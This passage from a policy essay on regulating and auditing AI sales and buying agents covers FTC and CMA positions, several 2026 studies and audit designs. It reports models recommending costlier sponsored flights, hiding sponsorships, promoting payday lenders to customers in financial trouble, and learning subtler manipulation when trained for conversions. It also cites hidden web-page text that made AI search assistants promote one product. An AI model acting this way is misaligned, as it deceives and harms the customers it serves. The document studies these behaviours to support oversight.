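The FTC takes a similar view. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in a September 2026 speech that existing consumer protection law covers the actions of companies' agents and that new laws aren't needed yet. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that he compared an agent to a tool that follows instructions, and argued that describing agents as if they were people helps companies avoid responsibility. No court has yet applied this position to a conversion-optimized agent.

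Ferguson has been more lenient toward companies that make general tools. In 2024, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, because any misuse would have been by other people. The FTC later withdrew the order under his leadership. Together, the two positions put most of the responsibility on the shop that uses a sales agent. A supplier that trained the agent on which replies lead to purchases has a weaker claim to have made a general tool, but Ferguson's statements don't settle who would be liable.

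In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 on using AI agents under consumer law. A business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance carries weight because the authority can decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

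Under these positions, a business can't excuse itself by blaming the machine, but it is no easier to find out what the machine did. An employee who misleads a customer can give evidence about her instructions and her bonus, whereas a business that uses an AI agent may have at most a transcript of the conversation.

### When the pressure is in a conversation

Amazon showed millions of people much the same cancellation pages, so the FTC could take screenshots, count the clicks and show a jury what a typical member saw. A coffee machine shop's AI sales agent, by contrast, writes a new conversation for each visitor. It tells one visitor about cleaning and another about a discount that ends tonight, and neither knows what the other was told.

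An inspector who tries the chat a few times could easily miss a dark pattern. If the agent invents a shortage in one conversation out of 200, an inspector who holds 50 conversations has a 22% chance of seeing it. On a platform with 400 million customers who each chat once, the same rate would produce two million false claims. Detection is even less likely if the agent invents shortages only for people who seem hesitant, because an inspector with a checklist may not sound hesitant.

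Some existing bans, such as those on false claims about stock, apply easily to AI sales conversations. An authority can check a claim that two machines are left against stock records, whether the claim appears in a chat or on a product page. Other bans describe a layout, such as a highlighted button that seems to be the only option, and these have no exact equivalent in a conversation. Courts would also have to decide whether a single reply written by a model counts as part of an "interface" under Article 10.

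Steering customers with true statements, such as the faint praise for unsponsored titles in the e-book experiment, is the hardest case for enforcement. Each reply may break no rule, so an authority would have to compare many conversations, rather than rely on a single complaint, to show that the agent treated sponsored products differently.

Evidence of intent is also different with a trained agent. At Amazon, people discussed the designs and decided to keep them. With an agent, a supplier may have collected the sales chats, a developer may have set the reward, and a manager may have approved a version because its conversion rate was higher. Each could truthfully say they never told the agent to mislead anyone.

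This matters more for deciding how severely to punish a practice than for deciding whether it is illegal. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show deception, and the test under Article 10 is a practice's likely effect. But US civil penalties under ROSCA depend on what the company knew or should have known. A shop that never reads its agent's conversations would leave fewer emails showing what it knew than Amazon did, so it could benefit from not checking. Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" suggests that the FTC would look to a company's records of its agents.

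Remedies for AI sales agents are also harder to write. The FTC could order Amazon to add a clear button for declining Prime, and anyone could check that it was there. An order to remove one misleading phrase from a sales agent would do little if the company kept training it for the same reward, because the next version could learn another phrase with the same effect. When Williams and colleagues filtered manipulative examples out of a model's training data, the model sometimes manipulated in subtler ways.

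The EU's payment rule for AI agents avoids part of this problem by regulating who pays the provider rather than what the agent writes. An authority can read a commission contract once instead of judging millions of conversations. But the rule wouldn't cover the coffee machine shop's own sales agent if the agent only gave advice, and customers already know that the shop profits from a sale.

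## Audits: what outside tests find and what inspectors would need

Comparing many conversations is easy for researchers who write the agent's instructions themselves. They can tell a model that certain companies are sponsors, ask it the same question hundreds of times and count what it recommends. Teams that did this in 2026 learned a good deal about how models behave when someone pays for influence, but less about the agents companies run, because those companies keep their instructions private.

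### A sponsored flight at almost twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and the University of Washington had 23 language models play the assistant on a flight-booking site. The researchers picked sponsoring airlines at random for each trial and encouraged the model to favor them, but left the decision to the model. The customer could take a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one for little more than half the price. Across 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

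In a second test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. The last column shows how often it then failed to disclose the sponsorship:

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
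| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of these five to recommend the expensive flight and the most likely to leave out the sponsorship, so an audit that published only one rate would give a misleading ranking. Every model would have passed a check for false statements, because the researchers found none about price, flight time or stops.

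The models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. A rich customer can more easily afford the higher price but gains nothing by paying it. When the customer couldn't afford either flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 31.5% of the time on average.

In a third test, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of replies. Every other model tested promoted them at least 60% of the time, despite the condition.

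These tests put models in an invented job, and the developers have since released newer models. Wu and colleagues conclude that each chatbot needs its own test, and that websites should share responsibility for their chatbots with the model developers.

### One set of replies, three scores

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with ten open models and two OpenAI models from the original list. By GPT-4o's grading, the open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of 1,000 trials, compared with 65% and 71% when two other models graded the same replies.

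Small technical choices had even larger effects. In an early attempt, the rate was 4.7% because the grading model reached its text limit before answering, and the software recorded each blank answer as "unclear". In another, the share of replies that hid the sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study, because the grader had read the word "sponsoring" in the booking model's private reasoning and counted it as telling the customer.

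A company facing a fine would have good reason to argue for the grader that gives it the lowest score. So inspectors would need to choose the grader in advance, publish its instructions and have people check a sample of its decisions.

Maier and colleagues also found that customers could protect themselves. When the customer asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% with the open models and to zero with the OpenAI models. The paper's title attributes this to the table, but asking for the cheapest acceptable flight with no table cut the rate to 2.4% with the open models, so the price rule probably accounted for most of the drop. That rule is more useful for choosing between two similar flights than between coffee machines. It can also mislead inspectors, because a test customer who asks precise questions about price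 may see almost no steering where a casual customer would see a lot.

### Commission steering in borderline decisions

Hotels and airlines pay travel sites different commissions. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, proposes a way to measure how much this affects what a site's AI agent gets people to book. A simulated traveler, which is also a language model, reads two messages about the same trip. An agent told to maximize commission writes one of them. The other is a bare template that gives the price, the commission rate and any extras. The traveler rates how well the trip seems to fit, how trustworthy the message is, and how risky and urgent the purchase feels. A fixed rule then decides whether the traveler accepts:

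(u − p) + m ≥ τ × b,

where u is what the trip is worth to the traveler, p is its price, b is the budget, and τ is the gain the traveler requires, as a share of the budget. The message's influence, m, is

m = b × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency),

up to a limit of 5% of the budget.

Suppose a woman with a $2,000 budget wants to gain at least $100 from a purchase. A trip costs $1,500 and is worth $1,560 to her, a gain of $60. She rates both the template and the sales message 0.9 for trust and zero for risk and urgency, but she rates fit at zero after the template and 0.5 after the sales message. The template adds $27 to her gain, for a total of $87, so she declines. The sales message adds $57, for a total of $117, so she accepts.

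In 143 such pairs, the simulated travelers accepted 81 trips after the sales message and 70 after the template, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. The sales message changed 13 decisions, 12 toward accepting and one toward declining. If it had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

2 × (1 + 13)/2¹³ ≈ 0.003.

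With a different model as the traveler, the difference was 3.5 points, based on only five changed decisions. In a larger run with that model, the difference was 3.0 points.

Liu suggests that a compliance report could state the main result as 7.7 additional commission-steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That rate is too high for ordinary customers, because the test included only trips the traveler was close to accepting or declining. If one session in five is that close and the message never matters in the others, the rate is about 1.5 per 100.

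The test also doesn't isolate the effect of commission. An agent told to serve the traveler might also have beaten the bare template, just by describing the trip. Liu's simulator could run such an agent, but the paired test didn't include one. Also, 55.9% of the commission agent's messages were refusals or hedges, far above the 20% limit in TourMart's quality check. The paired method is therefore more useful to an inspector than this estimate.

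### What a sales claim is worth in dollars

A merchant can also influence a buying agent through the wording of a product listing. Auditors could count how often the agent picks a product with a certain claim, but once it picks that product every time, the count can't measure how strong the claim is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this by raising the price of the product with the claim until the agent chose it only half the time. They call the percentage added to the price the claim's price-equivalent.

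Each trial showed the model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but added a sentence to one of them. The researchers tested eight price increases from 0 to 26%, and balanced which product came first because models choose the first option more often. They ran 113,472 trials across seven models.

At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose the headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." To find the halfway point, the researchers drew a straight line between the two tested prices on either side of it. Suppose the model chose those headphones in 55% of trials when they cost 12% more and in 22% when they cost 18% more. These shares are invented, but they reproduce the published result:

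12 + (18 − 12) × (55 − 50)/(55 − 22) ≈ 12.9%.

The sentence is worth about $17 to the seller on a $130 pair of headphones. For coffee machines, the figure was 15.0%, with a plausible range of 10.2% to 18.6%. That is about $30 on a $200 machine ($20 to $37).

Claims that look similar by one measure can be very different by the other. These are GPT-4o's results for headphones:

| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
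|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best-seller claim | 100% | 12.9% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (the rival's listing said one in ten returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

A true best-seller claim carries some information about quality, so an agent could reasonably pay something for it, and the price-equivalent isn't necessarily a loss to the shopper. The effect of the returns wording is clearer evidence of a mistake, because both listings contained the same fact.

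The figures also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price gap was 10%. Results also varied by product, with the price-equivalent of the best-seller claim ranging from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones. Buecheler and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of claims more than the exact percentages.

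### Buying agents in a shop with its own interests

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) followed buying agents through complete purchases in nine simulated marketplaces. Every task had one best product, which met all the customer's requirements and beat the alternatives on each stated preference. The researchers ran each task without and then with eight common sales techniques, keeping the catalog and prices the same. The techniques included sponsored placement, low-stock warnings and costs that appear late in the purchase. They favored randomly chosen products other than the best one, without misstating any relevant fact.

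Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time with the techniques off and 17.3% with them on. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In the simulated general store, sponsored placement alone reduced its score from 100% to 63.3%.

More reasoning helped in small catalogs but not in a large one. In a catalog of 2,112 products over 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol at a high reasoning setting found the best product 90% of the time with the techniques off. With them on, it failed in all 50 attempts, each time buying an acceptable product without looking past the first page.

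Li and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents fail in real shops. A sponsored product in a real shop is sometimes the best one, and the score counts a nearly perfect purchase as a failure. They partly fixed the problem by making the agent write down the customer's requirements first and giving it a tool to check its evidence before buying. This raised its success in the large catalog from zero to 80%, but took about 2.6 times as long to run.

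### Sending in test shoppers

The least intrusive kind of audit uses test shoppers, people or programs posing as customers. In a paired test, two shoppers ask the same question but differ in one respect, such as how rich or hesitant they seem. If a travel site recommended its partners' hotels to 60% of people who seem rich and 50% of people who seem poor, an inspector would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with about 400 conversations of each kind. A conversation with Javo costs 6 cents to run, and at that rate all 800 would cost about $50. Inventing believable customers, checking the grader and making some real purchases would cost much more.

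Rare conduct takes more conversations to detect. An inspector needs about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing a false claim that occurs once in 200 conversations. If the agent makes the claim only to hesitant customers, and to a quarter of them, 11 conversations with convincingly hesitant test shoppers would give the same chance, provided the inspector thinks of testing for hesitation.

Outsiders also can't switch off a sponsorship the way the researchers could in their simulations. They may see an agent recommend one brand of coffee machine 70% of the time without knowing whether the brand pays for this or makes the best machines. They could give the same catalog to a model with no sales instructions and compare the recommendations, although that model would have biases of its own.

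A company could pass an audit by giving its best-behaved agent to anyone who looks like an inspector, such as a new account with no past orders. It could also block automated visitors. CAVEAT's marketplaces, which imitate the defenses of real shops, require a robot check when a visitor sends 12 requests in 10 seconds. An audit program would need permission to bypass such checks, or it would have to send requests slowly enough to avoid them.

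Companies can object that test shoppers break their terms of use, take up capacity and distort their sales figures. Their case for secrecy is weaker, because a test shopper sees only what any customer could see and an invented customer has no privacy to protect. Privacy becomes an issue when an AI agent relies on years of a customer's purchases, because inspectors would then need volunteers willing to share their accounts.

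### Reading the prompts, rewards and logs

An inspector with access to a company's records could see which brands the standing instructions favor, what the training rewarded and which versions the company tested. The reward definition may be the most revealing of these. Before the model in the "Moloch's Bargain" experiment wrote anything, an inspector could have seen that its reward formula ignored accuracy.

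Inspectors would need to test a sales agent even if its prompt tells it to serve the customer, because instructions alone are poor evidence of good behavior. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more than they did without that instruction, often over 90% of the time. In the replication, the same kind of instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

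The steering may also happen before the model responds. A shop's software often searches the catalog and gives the model a few products to choose from. If the software selects those products by profit margin, the model can give honest advice about coffee machines that are all overpriced. Neither the prompt nor the chat would reveal the steering, so the inspector also needs to see which products the software included and which it left out. TourMart wouldn't detect this kind of steering either, because it measures the effect of the message and takes the choice of trip as given.

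Finding harmful messages in the logs takes a lot of work because they are rare. At the rates in its own audit, Javo would have produced about 2,900 problem messages out of perhaps 1.8 million. A grading model that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the acceptable messages would raise about 18,000 false alarms. Roughly six out of seven flags would be wrong, and checking every flag at two minutes each would take people about 700 hours. Reviewing a random sample would take less time and still give a good estimate of the overall rate, though it could miss a small group of customers whom the agent treats badly.

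The secrecy objection is stronger here. A rival that obtained a successful prompt could copy it in an afternoon, and a reward definition may have taken years of testing to develop. Liu also warns that a company could use an audit's steering score as a reward to train a more effective steering agent. Inspectors could reduce the risk of copying by reading the records on the company's premises and taking away only their findings.

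Chats also contain health problems, family details and money worries that customers never agreed to share with an inspector. Tannenbaum withheld the historical conversations behind *ChatGPT Can't Sell* because privacy and consent terms varied by source. As a compromise, the company could remove names and let the inspector run approved searches that return only counts. It could also keep a copy of each version of the agent, so that inspectors can test the version customers used on a given date with their own questions. This protects customers' chats, but the company would also have to preserve the catalog and prices from that date.

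### A sales target with limits

An inspector who can read the reward also needs to know what an acceptable one looks like. Tannenbaum proposes that a sales agent should maximize

E[QualifiedProgress(π)] − λ × E[ActionMisrepresentation(π)]

subject to ProductFit ≥ τ_f, ClaimSupport ≥ τ_c and ConsumerHarm ≤ τ_h.

π is the agent's way of behaving, and E is the average over its conversations. Qualified progress is an order, booking or sales lead from a customer the product suits, when the agent has the authority to arrange it. Action misrepresentation is an offer to do something the agent can't do, such as holding a venue without access to the booking system. λ is the number of units of progress that each such offer cancels out.

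The three limits apply no matter how much the agent earns. The threshold τ_f is the minimum fit between products and customers' needs, τ_c is the minimum standard of evidence for the agent's claims, and τ_h is the most harm to customers that the company may allow. Tannenbaum gives no numbers for them and hasn't trained an agent this way.

In a made-up example, version A of an agent makes 40 suitable sales and four offers it can't fulfill per 1,000 chats, while version B makes 35 suitable sales and one such offer. Each version's score is its suitable sales minus λ points for each false offer. If λ is 5, A scores 40 − 20 = 20 and B scores 35 − 5 = 30, so the company keeps B. If λ is 1, A scores 36 and B scores 34, so the company keeps A. Under this formula, a version can make false offers and still win if those offers bring in enough sales. A fourth limit would rule out any version that made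 too many false offers.

The company might require 95% of recommended products to meet every need the customer stated, 99.5% of factual claims to match its records, and no more than one customer in 1,000 to suffer a serious loss. An agent could meet all three requirements and still steer customers. If a $400 and a $520 coffee machine both meet the customer's stated needs, recommending the more expensive one every time satisfies the first requirement. True but selective statements satisfy the second. And if the agent caused serious losses for 4% of the most susceptible 2% of customers and nobody else, the overall rate would be 0.8 in 1,000, within the limit. Setting separate limits for each group of customers would help with this last problem, provided the company can identify the groups.

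### Keeping some customers on a neutral agent

To learn whether customers end up better off, which prompts and chats can't show, a company could run a randomized holdout, giving a small random share of visitors a neutral agent and everyone else the optimized one. After a few months, it would compare what the two groups paid, what they returned and whether they regretted buying. Tannenbaum likewise argues that future trials should commit in advance to measuring harm to customers along with the merchant's results.

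The company should count regrets per visitor, because an optimized agent also changes who buys. Suppose each agent serves 10,000 visitors:

| Per 10,000 visitors | Neutral agent | Optimized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 330 | 400 |
| Buyers who regret it after six months | 33 (10%) | 48 (12%) |

The optimized agent produced 70 more sales and 15 more regrets. If it didn't affect the other buyers, about one in five of the additional customers wished they hadn't bought, even though the overall regret rate rose only from 10% to 12%.

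If the optimized agent brings in 10% more revenue than the neutral one, keeping 5% of visitors on the neutral agent as a holdout costs a little under 0.5% of revenue. Finding enough buyers to survey is harder. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 12% takes about 3,900 answers in each group. If one buyer in ten answers the survey and 3.3% of visitors buy, each group needs about 1.2 million visitors. A large platform could get that many within days, but a coffee machine shop never could.

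An audit's result also depends on what it uses as a neutral baseline. A company could pass by comparing its optimized agent with a slow, vague one that makes it look good. Even a bare statement of facts can have an unexpected effect. One of TourMart's two simulated travelers took the plain template as a sign that the trip suited it well, while the other hardly reacted. A sensible baseline would be the same model with the same catalog, no sales instructions and no information about margins.

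A holdout would still miss harm that reaches both groups. If the shop raises its prices because the optimized agent sells so well, visitors with the neutral agent pay the higher prices too. Inspectors would also need to look up what comparable products cost elsewhere on the same day, to catch losses that customers don't notice.

This kind of audit exposes little about individual customers, because the company can report totals. The company would more likely object that the results reveal how much the agent adds to sales, which competitors, investors and the agent's supplier would like to know. Some companies may also call it unfair to give 5% of visitors a less capable agent, though it would be unfair only if the optimized agent is better for visitors.

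### Duties of loyalty

Audits need a standard to judge an agent against. A duty of loyalty would supply one by requiring an agent's provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own, as the law often requires of lawyers and trustees. EU rules give investment firms a narrower duty, called best execution, which requires them to get clients the best available result when carrying out their trades. Liu considers this the nearest existing model for agents that book travel because it explicitly requires measurement, though the measurements used for share trades don't apply to hotels.

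The duty makes the most sense for buying agents and for platform assistants that present themselves as advisers. Tannenbaum argues that a general assistant has no reason to favor one merchant's revenue, and that merchants who want a salesperson should use a separate agent that is openly one. On this view, a travel assistant would break its duty by recommending a sponsored flight that costs almost twice as much and offers no added benefit, even if it disclosed the sponsorship. A shop's own chatbot would only have to be honest.

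Under a duty of loyalty, the provider would have to justify what its assistant recommended, and the customer wouldn't have to prove deception. If she found that the assistant had passed over a cheaper identical flight, the provider would have to give a reason connected to her needs. Like the rule that Greubel and colleagues propose for financial products, this duty would work only where an authority can tell which product is better.

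A loyal agent can also fail through incompetence. CAVEAT's buying agents had no sponsors and no instructions except the customer's request, yet the marketplaces diverted them in most tasks. A provider could therefore meet its duty of loyalty while its agent still gave users' money to whoever bought the top position. Covering this failure would also require a duty of care, meaning a minimum standard of skill. Authorities could test for that skill with matched marketplaces like CAVEAT's.

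A duty of loyalty would mainly cost providers commissions and advertising revenue, which they might recover through subscriptions. People who can't pay might then lose access to a free assistant. Providers could also object that they can't prove their loyalty without disclosing confidential contracts with merchants. And an agent needs to know a user's budget, household and habits to act in her interest, so a strict duty could encourage providers to collect more personal data.

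### What audits of one agent at a time miss

All ten shops in the kettle market could pass every audit described here and still end up poorer. Their agents could tell the truth, recommend suitable kettles and leave customers satisfied. An inspector looking at one shop would find nothing wrong, because the waste appears only when all ten shops are considered together.

The same problem affects claims aimed at buying agents. A best-seller claim worth 12.9% when one listing has it should be worth about nothing when the competing listing has it too. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr in which hidden text on web pages made AI search assistants promote one product and discredit its rivals. A test of any one seller would have shown that the trick worked, but as more sellers used it, the assistants recommended every product less often.

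Small harms can also stay within every shop's limit and still add up for the customer. If each agent misleads one customer in 1,000, someone who talks to 20 agents a month has about a 21% chance of being misled at least once in a year. Millions of people may also rely on the same model to buy for them, so a trick that works on one buying agent could work on many. Human shoppers make different mistakes, which limits what a seller can gain from any single trick. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results, the number of agents buying it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60.

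Pooled reporting would address part of this. Every quarter, each seller above a certain size would send an independent body the same set of figures, such as the number of chats, orders, returns and refused refunds, average prices, the share of recommendations that someone paid for, and the supplier and version of its AI agent. Sellers with holdout groups would report figures for those customers and for all others separately.

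Pooling survey results across shops would let inspectors detect problems that no single shop could. Suppose 500 small shops use the same supplier's agent, and each surveys 40 buyers who used it and 40 who used a neutral agent. If the true regret rates are 12% with the supplier's agent and 10% with the neutral one, the standard error of the difference at one shop is about 7 percentage points, far too large to detect a 2-point difference. Across all 500 shops it is about 0.3 points, which is small enough to detect the difference reliably. The supplier could then correct the agent once for all the shops.

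Reports on total sales by product category would also help separate diversion from market expansion. If kettle shops with agents report 10% more orders but total kettle sales don't rise, most of those orders probably came from other shops. The figures would be much more informative if adoption varied at random between categories, following the design of the French job-counseling trial. Average prices would show whether shoppers pay more as agents spread, which a holdout at a single shop can't reveal.

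The pool would be useless if each seller graded its own conversations. The three graders in the flight replication differed by 24 percentage points on identical replies, which is more than many of the differences inspectors would be looking for. One body would have to grade a sample from every seller, using the same grader and the same definitions of a return and a complaint. The list includes refused refunds because they can make a seller's return rate look better than it is.

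Sellers would have a legitimate worry that tacit collusion might become easier if rivals could see one another's current prices and conversion rates. To reduce that risk, the independent body could publish only category totals, several months late, and leave out categories with few sellers. Totals also protect customers' privacy, but they don't show how many customers switched shops. A payment company could supply that count without identifying the customers.
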